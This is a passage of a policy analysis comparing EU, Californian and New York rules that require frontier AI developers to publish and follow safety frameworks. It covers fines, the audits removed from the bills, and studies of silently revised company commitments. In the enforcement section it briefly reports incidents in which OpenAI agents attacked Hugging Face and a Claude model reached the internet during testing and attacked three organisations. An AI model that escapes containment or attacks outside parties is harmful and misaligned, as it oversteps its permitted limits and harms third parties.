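That condition gives companies a lot of discretion. A signatory could argue that the AI Office already has the full text, so publishing a summary isn't necessary to assess the risk. An outside researcher could reply that companies and regulators both miss things, so assessing risk properly requires independent scrutiny. The Code doesn't resolve this disagreement, and the company makes the initial decision. CSET considers this limited disclosure a significant weakness.

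The Code also has an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase risk, and must create no materially different danger. A company doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models qualify. The exemption matters less at the frontier, because a developer's newest model usually outperforms its older ones. The developer also can't easily use a rival's model as the reference, because it would need detailed information about that model, including its weights.

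California's law largely fills this gap for the biggest American developers, because it requires them to publish a full framework. The gap remains for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and for those that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations. The California law's own weakness is that no agency automatically receives the unredacted text. A company subject to both regimes must show the AI Office what it redacts from the version published in California, although Article 55 requires the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

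Signatories to the EU Code commit to writing a framework, following it and showing it to the regulator, so it is a stretch to describe the European version as a duty to publish and follow one.

### The four releases under the Code

Suppose the hypothetical developer in the California examples, which promised "appropriate safeguards" if its model completed more than 20 of 100 biology tasks, has also signed the Code.

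If the company skips the test, it breaks both the Code and Californian law. To fine it, the Commission would have to prove that it infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. That shouldn't be hard if the company ran no other test for biological risk, since Article 55 directly requires evaluation. If the company instead replaced the promised test with a better one, it would still break Californian law by not following its framework, but it might well satisfy Article 55.

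The competitor that promised a weaker test and ran it does not violate California's law, but it too falls short of the Code, which requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, whatever the company's framework contains.

If the company invents a score of 12, the lie is illegal in California. It would be harder to sustain in Europe, where the company would also have to fabricate a description of the test and random samples of the model's answers. The Commission can fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That clause also covers failures to answer formal information requests, so a defence lawyer might argue that it doesn't apply to a report the company sent unprompted. The Commission could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the results. An honest executive who relied on a bad record would have some protection in both places, but in Europe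 only if the mistake wasn't negligent.

The outcome changes most clearly when the model completes 35 tasks and the company releases it with a simple keyword filter. In California, the company can probably defend the filter as "appropriate". But Samwald and colleagues define that word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Measure 5.1 also requires safeguards to withstand people who try to get around them. A filter that a user can defeat by rephrasing a question almost certainly fails. The company would also have to tell the AI Office why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

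In the last case, the company raises its threshold from 20 to 50 and releases the same model with no extra safeguards. California allows this as long as the company publishes a justification that isn't misleading. The Code allows changes too, but the new threshold has to keep the risk acceptable, and the updated framework must still be state of the art. Pointing out that competitors have released similar models doesn't show either. The release would probably breach the Code unless the company had learned something that made 20 look too cautious, such as evidence that the tasks were much easier than real laboratory work.

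The AI Office might still learn of the change only after the release, since the company has up to five business days after approving an updated framework to send it. If the company publishes no summary, the public might never learn of the change from the European documents.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | AI Office | Public | Public |
| Substantive standard | State-of-the-art assessment; risks acceptable under criteria the developer must justify | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework |
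| Release condition | Developer must find the risks acceptable | Only what the framework sets | Only what the framework sets |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes in detail how it handles this |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
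| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new supervisory office |

### Fines and powers since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and impose fines. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Other laws, such as the EU's product liability rules, cover compensation for victims.

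For the developer with $50 billion in revenue from the earlier example, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If running the test again means a week's delay at a cost of about $9.6 million, skipping it pays only if the chance of the maximum fine is below about 0.6%:

$9.6 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 0.0064 = 0.64%

A real fine might be much smaller than the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and the company's commitments under the Code. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the break-even chance would rise to 6.4%. The company would still have far more reason to run the test than it has under California's fine.

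Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where that is "necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk too, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office therefore needs people who can test frontier models, but it has few of them.

In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose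 models by 2030.

So far the office has mainly asked for information. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

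He was answering a question about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed a similar case, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the two cases as the first test of the new powers. The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient, then sent them requests for information, according to the summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

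In a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

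The Commission may not have a case, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers that.

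The answer also matters for the Code, whose signatories promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. If the research exemption covers everything before release, little binding law supports that promise until the model reaches the market.

### One model or two kinds of regulation

Europe and the American states have arguably adopted a single model with local variations. Each relies on a document in which the developer sets its own thresholds, picks its own tests and reviews its own performance. A company can reuse most of the text. CSIS's finding of an emerging consensus fits this reading, and so does the Commission's dependence on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding European duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked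 the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

Alternatively, the regimes may use a similar document for two different kinds of regulation. Fine argues in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the California and EU laws have little in common beyond the general idea of governance. Her comparison is only partly relevant, because it draws heavily on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, which are separate from its rules for frontier models. Comparing the Code and Article 55 directly with the state laws gives stronger support for this view.

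Article 55 requires a developer to meet an outside standard, though a vague one, and treats the developer's framework as evidence of whether it did. The California and New York laws require a developer to follow its own framework. The two states can therefore penalise a company that breaks a strict framework, even if it keeps its model safe by other means, but they can't penalise a company for breaching its framework if it fully follows a weak one. The Commission has a better case against the company with the weak framework, because that company may have failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

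The second reading fits the law's text better, but it is less convincing as a description of what regulators have done, because by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company. A decision against a developer that had followed its own framework would show that the difference matters in practice.

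## How the bills narrowed to a common core

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework began as one part of SB 1047, a much stricter bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Over the next year and a half, lawmakers in California and New York dropped most of the stricter provisions but kept this duty.

### SB 1047 and its veto

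The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish a redacted copy and make sure its staff followed it. The protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance easily. A promise of "appropriate safeguards", like the one in the earlier examples, would probably have been too vague.

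The bill also contained several provisions that SB 53 lacks:

- Developers had to be able to shut down a model's training, and every copy under their control, promptly.
- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.
- From 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report.
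- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.
- A new Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly updates to the compute threshold.
- If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. Damages and injunctions were also available.

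For a model that cost $500 million to train, the first fine could have reached $50 million, or 50 times SB 53's maximum. The hypothetical developer that raised its threshold from 20 tasks to 50 released its model with no extra safeguards. Under the ban on unreasonable risk, the Attorney General could also have argued that this release was too dangerous, even if the company's own protocol allowed it.

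Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he had worked all year with Anthropic, open-source advocates and others to refine it, CIO Dive reported. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed it, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and compute, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. But he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

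Lawmakers later removed the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing clusters, although Newsom hadn't specifically criticised any of these in his message. He did criticise regulating only the largest models, yet the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test.

### The California report's case for verification

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and independent outsiders would check the disclosures.

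Much of the argument draws on the history of tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. The companies still funded public statements that stressed uncertainty, and they lobbied to keep the warning on cigarette packs to a single line. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the public needs access to what companies know, but that access isn't enough, because companies can mislead people even when good evidence is available. They argue that energy companies did something similar, modelling global warming accurately in private while casting doubt on it in public.

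Both industries hid what they knew, but an AI developer may not know how dangerous its model is. Forcing it to disclose more won't help much then. The report also addresses this case, arguing that developers alone can't fully understand such a new technology. Outside evaluators can find what a company missed because there are many more of them, with more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer.

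The report took no position on any particular bill, but a law that closely followed its advice would have required some outside verification as well as disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that early policy choices can shape a technology's regulation for a long time, which is a reason to worry about leaving verification out of the first law.

### SB 53 gains an audit and loses it

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, concentrated on disclosure, and in early July 2025 it had no audit requirement. In its 16 July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) identified this as a gap, citing the California report and a bill with annual audits that New York's legislature had just passed. Wiener agreed to add annual independent audits from 2030. The auditor would check whether a developer had complied with its protocol. It would also check whether the protocol was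 clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices, which would have made it harder for developers to avoid scrutiny through vague wording.

The main worry about audits was that the field was too immature. People who commented on a draft of the California report said that evaluators lacked agreed standards and often couldn't get access to the models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by delaying the requirement, giving auditors more than four years to prepare for a market that the law would create. The committee had already proposed adding audits to SB 1047 in 2024.

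The new clause lasted about seven weeks. Amendments dated 5 September removed it, and a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) puts it first in a list of changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also:

- raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers with yearly advice from the Department of Technology;
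- removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, leaving outside testers unprotected;
- replaced the publication of assessments of internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

The July text required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail". The legislature dropped those words in September, which allowed the protocol to be vaguer. But it made the duty to follow the protocol more explicit by adding "comply with" to the July requirement to "write, implement" and publish one.

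### New York changes course

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. According to Cooley, the New York bill required an annual audit with a published report, banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. The amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed all three provisions. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation could have cost a developer $10 million under the original bill and a repeat violation $30 million, but the limits are now $1 million and $3 million.

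A week's delay cost the developer in the earlier example about $9.6 million, so running the test would have been slightly cheaper than skipping it and being certain to pay a $10 million fine.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Disclose whether it exists | No | No | No |
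| Duties on compute providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | From 2030 | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for certain employees | Yes, including contractors | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

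New York's amendment also added some requirements. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the original required neither transparency reports nor a register of large developers, and its safety protocol was less prescriptive about governance and mitigation than the framework that replaced it. The amended law requires more information than the original in some areas, but it gives outsiders less power to check that information and gives the state no direct power to stop a dangerous release.

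### Nine frameworks compared

The CSIS comparison, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, covers nine policy frameworks: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, the Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts measures, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed in July 2025. Caroli and Mehta find four measures in all nine. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks.

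The frameworks differ in scope. SB 1047 covered compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 covers only developers. Coverage under Michigan's bill depends on how much a company spends on computing, and could extend to a model that cost just over $5 million if the company had spent enough on other models. The EU framework covers more kinds of risk.

The nine frameworks with the same four measures are far from independent, which makes their similarity weaker evidence of agreement. Wiener wrote two of them, and New York rewrote its law to match one of his. Caroli and Mehta chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic had written it to influence this legislation, so some resemblance was likely. The publication duties also differ considerably, since the EU Code requires only a summary, and only where necessary.

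No later state bill included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Legislators repeatedly added outside evaluation to drafts and then removed it, although Illinois kept it.

### Why the stricter provisions disappeared

The most plausible account combines several explanations: a small group of experts and advocates supplied the template, company opposition and governors' vetoes limited what could be added to it, and New York then copied the result.

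*Shared experts and drafters* help explain why the rules look alike. CSIS points out that Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, vice-chaired another. Advocacy groups overlapped as well. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the 2024 veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint statement with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The two groups then sponsored SB 53.

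But the influence of these experts doesn't easily explain why the bills became weaker, because several of them wanted stricter requirements. Bengio said that companies should not "grade their own homework", and the California report argued for independent verification. The explanation would be stronger if early drafts showed that the experts themselves gave up on audits.

*Company preference* fits the direction of the changes better. Anthropic's proposal focused on disclosure by the largest developers, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited it nine days later when adding a $100 million revenue test to SB 53. Anthropic then supported the bill in a letter that the committee reproduced. The letter said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many rivals already followed, and contrasted the bill with SB 1047's technical mandates. Companies have less reason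 to fight a law that mostly requires what they already do. Anthropic also argued that the law would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, so avoiding stricter rules may not have been its only reason for supporting the bill.

The committee's description of the September changes is direct evidence that opposition mattered, but it doesn't show that every company wanted the same thing. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had welcomed the 2024 veto (CalChamber, 2024), still opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. Together with two technology trade groups, it complained that the revenue test left out dangerous models from small companies. The California report had given a similar warning, but the legislature kept the test. Letters from the summer of 2025 that specifically objected to the audit clause would show whose opposition mattered.

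*The threat of a veto* is clearest in New York, where Hochul made the amendments a condition of signing the bill. In California the evidence is indirect. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and the Assembly committee had voted 10 to 0 for the version of SB 53 that included audits, which suggests that the pressure to remove them came from outside the committee. Even so, a governor who threatens a veto may be responding to companies, to the federal government's hostility to state AI laws, or to sincere doubts about the bill. Records of the governors' negotiations with legislators would help distinguish these motives.

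*Caution under uncertainty* is a good reason not to write specific tests or thresholds into a statute, which could soon be out of date. It could also justify delaying audits until there are competent auditors. It is a weaker reason to repeal a requirement that would not have started until 2030, and it hardly explains cutting fines or removing whistleblower protection. If caution was the main motive, legislators should become more willing to require audits as auditing methods improve. SB 53 provides for yearly advice on its definitions, but not for a similar review of whether to require audits.

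New York copied most of the final text of its RAISE Act from California's law. The original bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries and selected developers by their spending on compute. The amended version uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and $500 million in revenue, and New York is unlikely to have chosen both independently. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this an example of the "Sacramento Effect", California's influence on other states' laws. A common standard saves companies from preparing different documents for each state.

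Copying doesn't always weaken a law, though. California added an audit requirement in July 2025, partly because of New York's. Caroli and Mehta's "lock-in effect" is the stronger claim that SB 53 itself made other bills more like it. This is true only if New York would have kept more of its original bill had SB 53 never passed. That is uncertain, because the same companies would still have objected and Hochul could still have threatened a veto.

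Illinois adopted California's template without its limits, and more cases like that would suggest that local politics matters more than the precedent. The argument that SB 53 locks other states in would be much stronger if states repeatedly dropped audits to match it, even where companies had little influence and the governor supported audits.

### How far the agreement reaches

The pending state bills differ on whether to require outside review. As of June 2026, the Massachusetts bill had adopted SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and made outside assessment optional. Michigan's bill still required outside audits and allowed penalties for auditors who failed in their duties, but it was not close to passing. CSIS expects that legislators may drop the audit requirement as the bill advances. That would be consistent with lock-in, but also with ordinary company opposition, so the outcome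 in Michigan alone won't show whether lock-in is occurring.

Outside the United States, binding rules for developers are rare. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

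The gap is widest for evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which six were binding. Two of those six applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU. Self-assessment appeared in 90 of the 136, and independent assessment in 30. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit.

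The survey suggests an upper limit on how many jurisdictions require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, though it didn't cover that duty directly. The closest duty it covered was assessing systemic risk, and only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules in force that required developers to do this. Korea's law doesn't mention any catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria had drafted mandatory duties for developers but hadn't enacted them.

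Agreement among a few American states and the EU can matter a great deal, because American companies build many of the most capable models. Most of the others come from China, and neither the CSIS comparison nor the twenty-jurisdiction survey covers Chinese law.

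## What the duty has changed in practice

Supporters of the duty expect it to make companies keep their safety promises, because outsiders can compare a published framework with what the company did, and the law can penalize a company that breaks its promises. But if a state can fine a company only for breaking its own promises, the company can also lower its legal risk by promising less. Companies could therefore keep more of their promises while making weaker ones.

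The evidence covers a short period. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the European Commission's enforcement powers had existed for four. Because frameworks are public, there is much more evidence about what companies promise than about what they do.

### What companies promised before SB 53

The SaferAI study of twelve company frameworks came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it is a useful baseline. The lowest overall score was Cohere's 8%. Stelling and colleagues also scored each part of the framework separately, both for the median company and for one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

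| Part of the framework | Median company | Best existing practice throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse. Other industries worked out long ago how to put a senior executive in charge of risk, yet the companies' median score for doing so was 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, even the best existing practice scored only 39%, so immature methods probably explain more of the weakness there.

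Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers not yet identified. Several also measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for internal improvement than for holding companies to account. If the legal duty makes promises firmer, the frameworks in force today should score higher on the same criteria.

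### How companies revised their promises

The best evidence on what happened next is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and found that seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, checking whether each had changed and whether the company's own account of the revision (a changelog, marked-up copy or announcement) disclosed the change.

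Zhu counted only material changes, meaning those that alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens after a given test result. Replacing "we will invite outside testers" with "we may invite outside testers" is material, but rephrasing a promise without weakening or strengthening it is not.

Suppose a developer makes five material changes to its framework:

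| Change | Direction | Company's changelog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its biology threshold from 20 tasks to 50 | Weakened | "Raised the biology threshold" | Announced |
| "Will" invite outside testers becomes "may" | Weakened | "Updated our approach to outside testing" | Partly announced |
| Drops its promise to publish test results | Weakened | No mention | Silent |
| Tests its security twice a year instead of once | Strengthened | "Doubled the frequency of security tests" | Announced |
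| Promises that the board will review releases | Added | "Added board review" | Announced |

The strict measure counts both silent and partly announced changes:

(silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40%

The lenient measure counts only silent changes, which gives one of the five changes, or 20%. New commitments have no earlier version to compare, so Zhu leaves them out when measuring whether changes strengthen or weaken existing commitments. Three of the remaining four changes (75%) weaken them.

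In the real frameworks, eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and companies failed to announce 64% of them clearly, or 30% on the lenient measure. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Google DeepMind only partly announced a change to its capability levels, saying it had "sharpened" them. One threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates". OpenAI gave no notice when it weakened its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access for testing. The new version contained only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned the change.

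Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48%. The mix varied widely. Anthropic's February 2026 revision weakened 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26, while Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11, strengthened 13 and added 57. When companies changed existing commitments, they usually loosened them, but the counts don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall because they don't measure how much each commitment matters.

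Companies also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict measure, they failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. It seems that companies usually mention the part of the framework they weakened but often don't say that they weakened it.

### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. Further runs of the model gave some different results, so Zhu re-examined another batch of 249. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies in the study, although its own revisions scored close to the average.

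The 64% figure held up better under these checks than the 30% figure. Re-examining the difficult cases lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their strict rates were a few points below Zhu's for the same sample. Most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

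The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a changelog mentions a section in which five promises changed, Zhu may count several unannounced changes where a more forgiving reader would see one adequate notice. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The 64% figure also excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found that its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, although Anthropic's written summaries missed or obscured two of them. Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction, because companies can satisfy both California's 30-day justification requirement and the EU Code's changelog requirement with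 general descriptions.

### Signs of the law's influence

Companies were weakening their promises before California passed SB 53. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause or delay with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. Fear of fines under SB 53 can't explain this earlier change.

The averages before and after SB 53 took effect are also inconclusive. The strict rate of unannounced change was 60% before 2026 and 67% afterwards, while the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. The first comparison covers three revisions before the law and five after it, from different companies, and one unusual revision could reverse either result.

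Individual changes show the law's influence more clearly. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and said in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The yearly review in California's law and the EU Code is only a minimum, so Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule.

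xAI's framework of December 2025 accepted a model for release if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026 the company had replaced this with general "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a margin of security, which resembles the language of the EU Code. Being dishonest less than half the time was a very low standard, but an outsider could at least check whether a model met it.

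Some companies now keep a separate document for compliance. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed a detailed promise about security audits that included independent checks and tests by well-known experts. The nearest equivalent in the compliance framework is a shorter statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

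SB 53 penalises a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework". If a court decided that this meant only the compliance document, a company could break a stricter promise in its separate voluntary policy without violating that part of the law. A prosecutor might argue that both documents count because both describe how the company manages catastrophic risk.

In its compliance framework, Anthropic goes beyond California's law in one respect by promising a changelog with each material update. But the company has withdrawn the texts of the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

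These examples offer only limited support for the prediction that companies will write weaker promises, since companies also have their own reasons to loosen a framework. Anthropic, for instance, said it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable while its competitors were not bound by them.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and gave access only to selected organisations, giving up sales of its strongest model. It had loosened the relevant promises in its safety framework two months earlier, so the decision may not show the framework working as intended.

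Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would not train a model whose capabilities required stronger security until that security was in place. Version 3.0 made the promise to delay depend on competitors. The promise applied if Anthropic had, or would imminently have, a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would delay development and release as needed. It could stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

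Version 3.0 also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list in version 2.2 had included cyber operations, the main concern with Mythos. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention this change.

The new policy may have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, but only if the company believed it had a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise the conditional promise would not have applied, and California would have had little basis for objecting to a general release. To check whether the policy required the delay, an outsider would have to know what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models.

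Anthropic was therefore cautious when its written promises had become weaker, which is a reason not to treat weaker wording as proof of weaker conduct. SB 53 is also hard to credit for the decision, since the law enforces only what the framework promises. Anthropic may have wanted to give software companies time to fix their security flaws, or to avoid lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Showing that the duty mattered would require evidence that staff used the framework to win an argument about the release.

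### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's firmer rule was to halt development of a "Critical" model until its safeguards were adequate. After the training pause of August 2026, the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the institute's own tests supported the rating.

The rating is some evidence that public thresholds work. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to rate the model only "High", but it chose the category with the most demanding consequences. A government institute could then compare that judgment with its own results.

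OpenAI then made the model available to customers, and it is much harder to check whether that release followed the rule. It did if the company's safeguards met the "Critical" standard, but OpenAI made that judgment itself. Even if the safeguards fell short, the release might not have broken the framework, which since April 2025 had allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had announced that exception in its changelog.

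OpenAI had also begun rewriting its framework in August, and because California gives developers 30 days to publish changes, it could be unclear which rules applied on the day of the release. Publishing a dated copy of the framework with each system card would solve this problem with little effort.

Anthropic acted more cautiously than the wording of its framework clearly required. OpenAI's framework was strictly worded but allowed an exception that could determine the outcome. A reader of either framework could not have predicted with confidence what the company would do.

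### Enforcement of SB 53

By early December 2026, California had not announced any penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex remained an allegation. OpenAI claimed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the group argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity in the framework before the release. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

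Companies may be keeping their promises because they fear a fine, and investigations take time, so the lack of penalties doesn't prove that the law has failed to deter anyone. But no court has yet decided how specific a framework must be or whose reading of an ambiguous promise counts. Companies can therefore keep using vague wording without knowing whether it will protect them.

California's main case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

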